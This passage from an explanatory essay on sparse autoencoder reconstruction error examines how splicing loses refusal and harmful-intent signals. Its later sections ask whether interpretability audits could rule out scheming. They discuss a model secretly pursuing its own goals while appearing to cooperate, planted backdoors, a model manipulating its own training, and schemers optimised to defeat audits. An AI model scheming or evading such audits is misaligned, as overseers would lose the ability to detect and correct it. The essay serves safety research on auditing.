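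The nonlinear part may also contain missing features. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, and the one for the nonlinear part did only slightly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better search for feature strengths, with the dictionary unchanged, lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly affected the nonlinear part. If that part came only from choosing the wrong strengths, it should have shrunk. The dictionary's directions may be slightly wrong, or the model may store some information in a form that no sum of fixed directions captures well.

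This division may also explain why larger SAEs do badly on the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a larger SAE's error on each token quite well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a constant. The linear part of the error also shrank on individual tokens as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly the same. By 16,000 features, the parts of the error that more features can't remove already dominate, so the same tokens remain hard to reconstruct. A token that SAEs of different sizes both reconstruct badly therefore doesn't necessarily require rare knowledge.

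Other experiments show that some of the missing content is learnable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared the Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs specialised in clinical text, for the same 9-billion-parameter model. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linear. The general-purpose dictionaries had evidently left out medical features that an SAE could represent. This directly supports the rare-knowledge version of the concentration view, at least for reconstruction. A larger dictionary won't always help, though. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which even an optimal dictionary leaves a feature in its error, for instance when that feature varies widely while the dictionary's features are inactive.

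Some of the gap appears to be ordinary linear processing that sparse features represent inefficiently. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, gave transcoders an additional linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip · x + b₂

TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, while the W_skip term passes the whole input through a single matrix. In Pythia-160M, splicing in an ordinary transcoder with 32 active features raised the loss by 1.23%, and adding W_skip reduced this to 0.73%. With 64 active features, the increase fell from 1.46% to 0.59%. The features remained about as interpretable as before. But the smaller increase doesn't mean that researchers understand more of the model, because part of the gap has moved into the matrix, which is not a list of readable features and which nobody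 has interpreted.

### One dominant direction

Delisle and Tan studied abnormally large activations, which appeared to be a clear case of damage without missing knowledge. Keeping the activations' dominant direction out of the SAE and adding it back exactly reduced the splice cost by 43.8% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.6% to 10.6% in the other eight models.

| Model | Reduction in splice cost | Reduction in reconstruction error outside the direction |
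|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The last column complicates the interpretation, because Delisle and Tan retrained the SAEs and so the new ones also reconstructed everything else better. In the old SAE for Qwen, about 63 of the 64 features active on abnormal tokens were partly aligned with the dominant direction, as were about 27 on ordinary tokens. Removing the direction freed those features to represent content. The old SAEs had also reconstructed the direction almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error lying along it. Much of the improvement in Qwen therefore probably came from recovering missing content.

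In GPT-2 and the three larger Pythia models, the loss added by splicing fell by several times as much as the reconstruction error, so a general improvement in content is less likely to explain the change. The new SAEs may have helped most at the few abnormal tokens that many later tokens attend to, where the error fell by about 60% in Pythia-1.4B. Alternatively, attention may be very sensitive to the exact value of the dominant direction. Correcting only that direction in the old SAEs' output would show which explanation is right. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because each measurement of added loss comes from one pair of SAEs and about 18,000 predictions.

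### Whether working through the residual can reach 99%

Researchers could also try to close the gap by repeatedly explaining whatever remains unexplained. John Wentworth and Rohin Shah disagreed about this in the comments on the 2023 dialogue. Wentworth argued that good science looks for a small set of variables that almost completely determine an outcome, and thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard. Shah replied that interpretability researchers already look for such sets, but don't recover 99% of the loss, even for single behaviours, without giving up sparsity. Wentworth answered that they should keep "drilling into the residual" until they do.

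Shah said that people had tried to recover 99% of the loss, but with existing methods this meant including a large fraction of the model, and an explanation that includes most of the model explains little. Shah guessed that the models themselves are messy at that level of precision, so better methods wouldn't remove the problem. Wentworth thought current methods were primitive and expected better ones to remove it. Shah also doubted that interpretability needs to reach 99% to be useful.

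Their 99% is a higher standard than later SAE results may suggest. A splice at one layer can score above 99% against zero ablation, but Shah was also talking about explanations of whole behaviours, which may involve many layers. Engels and colleagues provide more relevant evidence of the trade-off Shah described. They found that a larger dictionary leaves the nonlinear part of the error mostly unchanged in the middle layers, while allowing more active features per token reduces it.

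The two SAEs trained on the error left an average of about 56% of its variance unexplained. If every round of training a new SAE on the remaining error left the same share, four rounds would reduce the error to about a tenth, and each would add its own active features. Later rounds would probably remove a smaller share, since earlier ones would already have captured the easiest structure.

Delisle and Tan's result supports Wentworth's view. They found a specific cause for part of the error in Qwen, and removing it by adding a single coefficient cut the loss added by splicing almost in half. This is also a way of drilling into the residual, in the sense Shah agreed with: finding out why a method fails and fixing it. But the much smaller gains in the other models suggest that few such fixes will work across all models.

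### How much of the gap could hold missing capabilities

The retraining experiment gives the most direct estimate. In the Gemma models, 45% to 70% of the loss added by splicing remained after the corrections. If splicing adds 0.1 nats, or one percentage point on a ten-nat scale, about 0.045 to 0.07 nats could reflect missing content. Further training would probably lower these figures, but if the later layers relearned some of the missing content, the figures are too low. They are also limits on all missing content, including any noise or differences in phrasing that no task depends on, so the share that holds capabilities could be much smaller.

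Even at the low end, the mismatch explanation doesn't fully resolve the problem. Halving the loss from splicing still leaves a gap large enough to contain many rarely used skills, and the exam scores recovered by less than half.

This estimate can't be combined with the roughly equal split that Engels and colleagues found, because it separates mismatch from missing content, while theirs separates linear from nonlinear error. A feature missing from the dictionary belongs to the linear part of the error, but later layers may be able to infer it from the surrounding text, and the retraining estimate would then include the resulting loss under mismatch. A nonlinear error can permanently destroy information, and the estimate would include that loss under missing content. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several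 different quantities, and that the error includes both structure poorly suited to a sparse dictionary and mistakes in fitting the dictionary.

No general figure exists, partly because the split between missing content and splicing damage varies so much between settings. Corrections removed about a third to a half of the loss added by splicing with one SAE in Gemma, but about 90% with five SAEs in Llama, where the corrections could also change the SAEs' inputs. One dominant direction mattered a great deal in Qwen but hardly at all in Pythia-70M. A figure for one model, layer and SAE may therefore be a poor guide to others.

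The available studies also report only averages here, where a breakdown would be most useful. Researchers could train the corrections until the loss stops falling, then compare the corrected model with the original on rare tokens and multi-step problems. They would also need to train the same corrections on the model without an SAE to measure how much the extra training helps by itself. When Chen and colleagues removed the SAE from their corrected models, scores changed by up to about a point in either direction, compared with drops of only one to six points. An effect of that size could noticeably change the estimated share of the gap that is due to missing content.

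## What happens to refusal and other safety-relevant behaviour

Exam questions draw mostly on what a model learned from ordinary text, whereas refusals come from a later stage of training. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, seldom declines a request, so developers fine-tune it on conversations to produce a chat model that can refuse. An SAE can easily miss what this tuning added, because a harmful request followed by a polite refusal is rare in web text and missing it would add little to training error or loss. Researchers also often train SAEs on the base model's activations, which don't reflect the tuning.

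Chat tuning also has its strongest effects on a small number of tokens. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B by feeding activations from the base model's middle layer into the later layers of the chat model. Over 512 conversations, the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions was more than three times as high near the start of the response as over the whole response. A model usually begins to help or decline within its first few words. If a splice damaged only those predictions, averaging over hundreds of later tokens would dilute the damage.

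Much of the difference between the two models arises at the template tokens, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the divergence near the start of the response fell by about half. An SAE trained on plain web text gets no training on these markers.

### The refusal direction in two SAEs

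Earlier research tied refusal to a single direction in a chat model's activations. To estimate this refusal direction, researchers record the activation at the last token before the response for many harmful and harmless instructions, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They can do the same with an SAE's reconstructions. The SAE's fixed vector b cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

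r̂ = Δf₁d₁ + Δf₂d₂ + Δf₃d₃ + …

where each Δf is the difference in a feature's average strength between the two sets of instructions. If r̂ is close to r, the SAE has kept the signal that distinguishes the instructions the model should refuse.

In 2024, four researchers used this method with 64 pairs of instructions to compare two SAEs for the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations. They gave both SAEs 32,768 features and trained them on 400 million tokens with the same settings. They also wrapped the Pile text in the model's chat format, so missing template tokens can't explain the difference between the SAEs. The table shows the ordinary scores, with zero ablation as the baseline for loss recovered.

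| SAE's training text | Test text | Active features per token | Splice cost (nats) | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.390 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 0.502 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 97.1% | 80.8% |

On conversations, the two SAEs differed by only about one percentage point in loss recovered, but by much more in how well they represented refusal. The chat-trained SAE's r̂ was closer in direction to r, with a clearly higher cosine similarity, and had a much lower relative squared error, ‖r − r̂‖²/‖r‖². The chat-trained SAE achieved this with fewer active features per token, 57 against 75.

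The researchers also tested how many features it takes to describe the direction. They ranked each SAE's features by the size of Δf, kept the top k and refitted their coefficients to match r as closely as possible. The web-trained SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat-trained one. Of the chat-trained SAE's top three features, two were active at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. The web-trained SAE also had a feature for the end of harmless instructions, but its top two features were often active at the end of the model's own responses and on line breaks in chemistry texts.

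Anyone choosing between the two SAEs by the usual test, loss recovered on web text, would have picked the one that represents refusal worse. On the Pile, the web-trained SAE recovered 97.1% of the loss and the chat-trained SAE recovered 93.7%.

The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to justify using one of about 32,000 features to represent them, while text that merely mentions harm is common. The web-trained SAE did have a feature that responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared, so its dictionary seems to have contained a coarser concept related to refusal.

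They then trained two more SAEs on the base model's activations, one using conversations and one using the Pile. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the training text mattered more than which model the activations came from. The experiment used one small model with one SAE per condition, and the researchers did not count how often the spliced model refused.

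### How well base-model SAEs transfer

The problem looks much smaller when measured by average reconstruction error. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on base models' activations on web text, at three depths in each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then applied these SAEs to the corresponding chat models' activations on conversations. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the text changed and by another 2% to 3% when the model changed too. The base-model SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The Qwen SAEs hardly degraded, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

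The similarity of the two models' activations doesn't fully explain this. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On those tokens, the SAEs' squared error on the chat activation was still only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. So the SAEs captured some of what was specific to the chat model, mostly by activating different features. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning does more to change when existing features activate than to create new ones.

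However, the refusal direction was much harder to rebuild from a short list of features. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers chose the features that responded most to harmful instructions and found the combination of their directions that best matched the refusal direction. Eight features gave a cosine similarity of 0.30. Using 64 features raised it to 0.51, which still covered only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, even though the same SAE reconstructed chat activations nearly as well as web text on average.

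These results are compatible because refusal is one direction among hundreds. If that direction accounted for 0.5% of the variance in a set of activations, an SAE could miss it entirely and lose only half a percentage point of variance explained.

The 26% does not measure how much of the refusal signal a splice would preserve, though. The SAE has 65,536 features and uses about 100 for each activation, so its full reconstructions may keep much more of the direction than 64 selected features can. The fit also allowed only positive coefficients, so it could not subtract a feature that is active on harmless instructions, and such a feature was among the three most important in both Qwen SAEs. The result shows that a short list of features describes refusal poorly in this model, but the information could be spread over many more.

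### Chat behaviour left in the error

Minder and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour. They trained crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct the activations of two models at once. In a crosscoder, each feature has one strength shared by both models but a separate direction for each model, so researchers can look for features that matter only to the chat model. They trained theirs on a mix of web text and conversations, with about 100 features active per token.

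The researchers started from the base model's activation, replaced either the crosscoder's reconstruction or its error with the chat model's, and passed the result to the chat model's later layers:

- dictionary test: chat reconstruction + base error
- error test: base reconstruction + chat error

Swapping in the chat reconstruction shows how much of the chat model's behaviour the features carry, and swapping in the chat error shows how much remains in what they miss. Over full responses, the reconstruction removed 59% of the KL divergence that the base activations had caused, and the error removed slightly more. The two shares can't be added, since together they exceed 100%, but the part of the activation that the dictionary didn't explain evidently carried at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it did.

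Near the start of the response, the dictionary did far better, removing 78% of the divergence. Swapping in only the error left more than twice as much divergence. This is encouraging if refusals depend mainly on the first few words, but the measurement covered the second to tenth tokens, not the first, where a refusal often begins. The dictionary test was also easier than an ordinary splice, because it kept the base model's error, while a splice discards the error.

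One of their crosscoders contained several features related to refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to statements that stereotype a group. Others responded to false claims by the user and to questions about the model's own feelings. Safety-relevant features can appear in a dictionary without labelled examples, at least when the training text includes conversations. But this experiment measured predictions on the chat model's own responses to general requests, so the 59% and 78% are averages over all chat behaviour. The figures for refusal alone could be higher or lower.

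### Whether harmful intent survives reconstruction

Researchers can also test whether they can still read a safety-relevant fact from the reconstructed activations. They train one linear probe, a classifier that scores each activation by a weighted sum of its entries, on the original activations and another on the reconstructions. If the second probe does worse, the SAE has probably discarded or weakened something relevant.

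Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for harmful intent in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025). They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts, some with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals). A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. They then tested whether the probes generalised to 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks and harmless tasks applied to harmful-looking text, such as repeating it in capitals.

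Probes trained on the original activations had an AUROC above 0.999 even on these unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The next table shows how much lower it was for probes trained on reconstructions.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
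| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstructions were nearly as useful as the original activations. On unfamiliar ones, the probe's AUROC on reconstructions was about 0.95, so it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 in 20 pairs, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 on the original activations. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this damage. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations removed less than a fifth of the damage.

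Smith and colleagues concluded that the reconstructions lose relevant information. The drop on unfamiliar prompts is consistent with that, but the information may also have survived in a form that the probe didn't learn to use from the training prompts. If harmful intent and some accidental feature of the training prompts both separate the two classes, and reconstruction weakens only the first signal, a probe trained on reconstructions will rely more on the accidental feature and generalise worse, even though harmful intent is still present. Training another probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. If that probe also fell short, the information would be missing, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

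Probes on the SAE's features did worse than expected from the results of probes on its reconstructions. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features could, but it generalised less well than a probe on the original activations. Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely, missed some of them, or represented misleading cues just as well as genuine ones. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations are true, and they reduced their work on SAEs partly because of these results.

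They also cite a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE-based probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Such comparisons matter for using SAE features as detectors, but they don't show whether a spliced model would be less able to deceive. The same applies to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

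### When the search misses an existing feature

Researchers may also fail to find a feature because of how they searched for it. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that track whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question, which they call answerability, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* This matters for safety because a model that can't recognise an unanswerable question is more likely to invent an answer. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features for a chat version of Gemma 2, and selected features using 2,000 questions about short passages. Half of the questions couldn't be answered from the passage.

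On similar questions, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. The researchers then tried both on other kinds of question, including equations with an undefined variable and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities. The features' performance there ranged from almost random to better than the linear probes. At layer 31, several features transferred well to equations, and a few did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original questions but not on the new ones.

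At layer 20, the selected features mostly failed on the celebrity questions. When the researchers searched the same SAE more closely, they found other features that worked well on those questions, as well as on equations and a set of yes-or-no questions. The first search had missed these because it selected features using only one dataset. If the researchers had stopped after that search, they might have concluded that the SAE lacked the concept.

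Minder and colleagues found a related problem in crosscoders that penalise the size of features. Training can shrink a feature's direction for the base model to zero even though the base model uses the concept. The concept then appears unique to the chat model, and the base model's share of it ends up in the reconstruction error. In their comparison, most of the features that appeared unique to the chat model failed their test for this artefact and a related one. Limiting the number of active features, instead of penalising their size, largely removed both artefacts.

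### Rare concepts and specialised SAEs

SAEs do miss some features. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods in a large SAE, but not for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. They argued that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE may need a billion features to capture it reliably.

A simple calculation shows where such a number could come from. Suppose the k-th most common concept appears in a fraction 1/k of tokens, and an SAE with n features learns the n most common concepts. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens then has rank one billion, so the SAE needs a billion features to learn it. Real SAEs don't learn concepts strictly in order of frequency, since a rare concept with a large effect on the activations may get a feature before a common one with a small effect. Some evidence from image data also suggests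 that whether an SAE learns a concept depends on the concept's frequency. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of birds with purple undersides, which are rare in its data. None of the four images retrieved through the SAE for this concept showed the right colour.

The relevant frequency is the one in the SAE's training text, which researchers can change. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of a selected dataset, the same calculation gives 10,000 features instead of a billion. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used this idea to build specialised SAEs. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a web corpus, then fine-tuned an existing SAE for Gemma 2B on them. With the same number of active features,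 splicing this SAE into the model harmed predictions on physics text less than splicing in one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Its features also covered more of the rare words. Results were similar for toxic text.

They also changed what training minimises. Instead of the average loss over N examples, they used a tilted loss:

(1/t) · ln[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

where each L is the loss on one example and t sets how much weight the worst ones get. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the ordinary average is 1.09. With t = 1 the tilted loss is about 5.4, and with t = 10 it is about 9.5, close to the worst case. In a very small story-writing model, an SAE trained this way had a slightly higher average error but a lower maximum error, and it reconstructed rare tokens better and more consistently. This is a direct example of an average score getting worse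 while the rare cases improve.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised features were useful. They took a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. It had been trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They then removed the features responsible for this, using either general or specialised SAEs, and measured accuracy separately for men and women in each profession. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with the general SAEs and to 88.5% with the specialised ones. The specialised SAEs also had more features active on the biographies (908, compared with 602 for the general SAEs).

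The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the features. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.0% with the general SAEs and 89.5% with the specialised ones. The advantage was larger when they cut both kinds of SAE to an eighth of their original width. Without retraining, the general SAEs then gave 48.6% and the specialised ones 78.8%. Specialisation therefore helped most where the general dictionary was too small to contain the relevant features, as the argument about rare concepts predicts. But it requires knowing which subject to specialise in, so it is less helpful for finding a dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of.

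### A missing feature and a lost behaviour

None of these experiments shows that a spliced model stops refusing. An SAE without a refusal feature might still reconstruct the refusal direction from many other features, as the web-trained Qwen SAE partly did. Even a badly weakened signal could be enough to trigger refusal. If a model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 4, and a dangerous request normally produces a signal of 10, the model would still refuse when the reconstruction preserves half of the signal, but not when it preserves a third. Later layers might also detect a harmful request from other features, such as those for words about weapons or terrorism.

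Conversely, a behaviour can suffer even when the reconstruction is good and the spliced model's average predictions have improved. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that reconstructions with the same squared error and the same number of active features can preserve different information. For example, suppose one coordinate of an activation represents a request's topic and another its harmfulness, and both vary equally. If one SAE halved the topic coordinate and another halved the harmfulness coordinate, their errors would be the same size, but a penalised linear probe would recover harmfulness more accurately from the first SAE's output.

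Deshpande then trained SAEs for GPT-2 small with the added objective that new linear probes should make the same predictions from the reconstructions as from the original activations. In three paired comparisons with ordinary SAEs, these SAEs had slightly lower reconstruction error, and splicing them in disturbed the model's predictions on web text 1% to 2.6% less. But in all three pairs, they lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points relative to the ordinary SAEs on a task that requires the model to work out which of two named people receives something. The differences are small and the task is unrelated to safety, but they show that a specific behaviour can get worse while average fidelity improves.

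A direct test would run a chat model with SAE reconstructions spliced in and count how often it refuses, deceives or pursues a hidden objective. Published results of this kind appear to be scarce, even for refusal, which is the easiest of the three to measure. The test would need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. An SAE that represents "mentions harm" but not "asks for something harmful" could make a model refuse innocent questions about weapons or crime, and counting refusals only on harmful prompts would miss this error. The test would also need ordinary tasks for comparison, to rule out a general collapse like LLaVA-Next's.

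## What an auditor can conclude from a recovered percentage

Few researchers have tested how spliced models behave on safety-relevant prompts, so an auditor may have little evidence beyond an average score. Arithmetic limits what that score can rule out.

### The bound on rare failures

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and an SAE misses this behaviour. The original model gives the dangerous token a probability of 99%, and the spliced model gives it about 0.0045%, so splicing raises the loss on that token by 10 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the rise is 0.00001 nats. If ablation raises the average loss by 8 nats, missing the behaviour lowers the score by about 0.0001 percentage points.

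The general rule is a form of Markov's inequality. Let c be the splice cost, and f the fraction of tokens on which splicing raises the loss by at least s nats. If the loss doesn't fall on any token, then

f × s ≤ c

A splice cost of 0.05 nats means that the loss can rise by 10 nats or more on at most 0.5% of tokens. But it could still rise by 10 nats on 0.4% of them, or by 1,000 nats on one token in 20,000. The average limits only frequency multiplied by severity, so a rare enough failure can be arbitrarily severe.

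The bound is weaker when splicing improves some predictions. If m is the total improvement divided by the total number of tokens, the limit becomes f × s ≤ c + m. The loss on a token can't fall below zero, so m can't exceed the original model's average loss. With an original loss of 2 nats and an average increase of 0.05 nats from splicing, an auditor can conclude from the average alone only that 10-nat rises affect at most 20.5% of tokens. Researchers can recover the tighter bound by averaging the increases separately, or by using the KL divergence.

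The table shows the highest score an SAE could reach if it failed by 10 nats on some share of tokens and were perfect on the rest, again assuming an 8-nat range.

| Share of tokens affected | Rise in average loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 98.75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 99.9875% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 99.999875% |

An auditor can rule out a failure from the average alone only if the score is above the one in that failure's row. A score of 99.9%, near the top of the published range, leaves 0.008 nats unrecovered, enough for a 10-nat failure on one token in 1,250.

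The test text must also contain the behaviour. An evaluation on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens has only a 12% chance of including an event that occurs once in a million tokens, and it takes about 3 million tokens to raise that chance to 95%. Yet a model that writes a billion tokens a day would produce such an event about 1,000 times a day. If the model misbehaves only after a trigger that never appears in the test text, a score of 100% is no evidence about the misbehaviour.

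Auditors can make this failure much easier to detect by collecting passages in which the dangerous token is more common. If it makes up one token in 100 instead of one in a million, the same failure lowers the score by 1.25 percentage points. But auditors can only collect such passages if they know what to look for.

### Whether an explanation could rule out scheming

Greenblatt and Shlegeris were especially concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. They meant their threshold of about 99% for audits for scheming, and based it on the small difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The sceptics in the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues argued that if researchers leave most of a model's components unexplained, those components could contain the scheming.

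The chance of missing the scheming depends on which components researchers manage to explain and how many of them would reveal it. Suppose researchers explain a random 90% of the components. If any one of three components would reveal the scheming, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are unexplained. If only one component would reveal it, the chance is 10%. But the explained components probably won't be a random sample. If researchers tend to fail on the unusual ones, all three could easily be unexplained.

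Even a complete explanation of a model might not rule out scheming. The sceptics imagined such an explanation as a huge program in which every variable has a meaning and every part makes sense on its own. They thought the parts could still interact in unforeseen ways that amount to scheming, unless the program was very cleanly organised. Even if interpretability research went well, they doubted that finding no sign of scheming would shift the odds against it by more than a factor of ten.

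Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. If the audit always clears honest models and catches 90% of schemers, a clean result cuts the odds of scheming by a factor of ten, which lowers the chance to about 2.4%. If the audit catches only half of schemers, a clean result lowers the chance to about 11%. One participant in the dialogue suggested thinking about audits this way because there is probably no single percentage of explained features at which a model becomes safe.

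It is hard to estimate what share of schemers an audit would catch, because researchers need scheming models to test it on. They can train such models deliberately, as "model organisms", but the sceptics argued that trainers limited to simple methods may produce scheming that is easier to detect than the kind that arises naturally. They also argued that trainers allowed to use any method can optimise the model against the audit and defeat tools that would have caught a natural schemer.

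Greenblatt has also argued that a scheming model probably reasons about its situation on a fairly large fraction of inputs, so a human-understandable explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the loss would probably have to include this reasoning. The bound above supports this if the reasoning affects the model's predictions. If the model reasons about scheming on 10% of tokens, and losing this reasoning raises the loss by 0.1 nats on each, the average loss rises by 0.01 nats. With an 8-nat range, an explanation that misses the reasoning then can't score above 99.875%.

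The argument depends heavily on those 0.1 nats. A schemer waiting for an opportunity tries to write what an honest model would write. If a splice removed its deliberation but left the cooperative answer in place, the loss might not change. Greenblatt had in mind a stricter standard than splicing in an SAE. The explanation would have to pass a test such as causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Such an explanation would have to account for why the model cooperates, whereas an SAE can score highly by carrying the deliberation in features that nobody has recognised.

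Greenblatt also allowed for two exceptions. The remaining 0.1% might be the part that matters, or the dangerous behaviour might not have come from ordinary training. Someone could have planted a backdoor, for example, or the model could have manipulated its own training.

The optimists in the debate largely accepted the high standard for "enumerative safety", the plan to list all of a model's features and check that none of them is deceptive. Nanda was fairly pessimistic about this plan and thought it would require something like 99.9%. Rohin Shah was pessimistic too, for much the same reasons as Greenblatt and Shlegeris. But neither Nanda nor Shah thought every use of interpretability needs such a high standard. Nanda thought explaining an important part of a behaviour, or even the gist of it, could be enough.

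### Uses that don't require a complete explanation

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, proposed one such use in the comments on the dialogue. Suppose we want to know whether a statement is true, and the answer is encoded in a model. The model may have one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this". If the two agree on every example that people can label, a probe trained on those examples could learn either one, and nobody could tell which. Marks suggested finding all features that classify the labelled examples correctly, and accepting a statement only if all of them mark it as true. Researchers could also look at how the model computes each feature and discard those that depend on social reasoning.

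This doesn't require explaining 99% of the model, but the list of features has to be short and include the right one. If each feature accepts 98% of true statements and their mistakes are independent, all the features on a list of five will accept 90% of true statements, but all the features on a list of 100 will accept only 13%.

Greenblatt thought the idea was reasonable but expected problems. Researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear gap between the real ones and the rest. The connections between features might be too numerous and too weak to interpret, or the model might not represent truth clearly at all on the questions that matter. More generally, if researchers understand little of what a model learned in training, a decomposition can look good even though the remainder could contain almost anything. Marks replied that a classifier only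 needs to be close enough to the intended concept, and that the difference between "true" and "humans think it is true" is large enough to recognise.

Marks also had a precedent from classifying photographs of birds, where the background is a misleading cue because certain birds usually appear against certain backgrounds. Researchers worked out roughly which attention heads of an image model dealt with location, removed them, and got a classifier that generalised better without better labels. Greenblatt suspected that this worked because the task is easy enough for the model to do even with a substantial part of it removed. Greenblatt also asked why features should be a better starting point than ordinary probes, since researchers can examine a probe's connections too. Marks hadn't considered that option and said it would be exciting if it worked.

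The dialogue lists several other hopes, each with an objection. One was that researchers could rule out bad behaviour without understanding most of the model, much as people can already rule out some kinds of bad reasoning by reading what a model writes before it answers. The objection was that there is no particular reason to expect the part they don't understand to be harmless. Another was that less ambitious applications require less understanding, but then it isn't clear why researchers should build up from small components instead of using simpler methods. Some hoped the same methods would explain a larger share of bigger models, while Greenblatt expected bigger models to be harder to explain.

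Partial explanations are most useful for finding a problem. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, imagined asking a model an innocuous question and seeing features for murder and deception activate. This would be informative even if most of the model remained unexplained, whereas their absence would mean little. The sceptics agreed that strong evidence of deception would be much easier to get than strong evidence against it. For instance, an auditor could use knowledge of a model's internals to construct inputs that make it misbehave. They expected a simple probe, or just questioning the model, to work better than a search through features.

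### Testing the cases that matter

An auditor can ask for the distribution of the per-token rise in loss as well as its average. If the 99.9th percentile is 0.5 nats, the loss rises by more than that on at most one token in 1,000. This still places no limit on the rise for the worst token in a million, and estimating that tail directly would take many millions of tokens.

Results on specific tasks support a more definite conclusion. Suppose auditors collect 300 dangerous requests that the original model refuses, and the spliced model refuses all of them too. The auditors can then be 95% confident that the spliced model fails to refuse no more than about 1% of such requests, because the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. This limit applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the 300, and the model could fail much more often on a new kind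 of jailbreak.

A more ambitious proposal in the dialogue was to explain only the safety-relevant components, but to explain more than 98% of what they do. This is attractive because a refusal mechanism, for example, might be much smaller than the whole model. The objection was that explaining a component this fully requires understanding the components it draws on. A feature that means "this request is dangerous" depends on the model's representations of chemistry, weapons and people's intentions. Choosing the components is also difficult, since an unanticipated behaviour may depend on parts that nobody has marked as relevant.

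### Keeping the unexplained part visible

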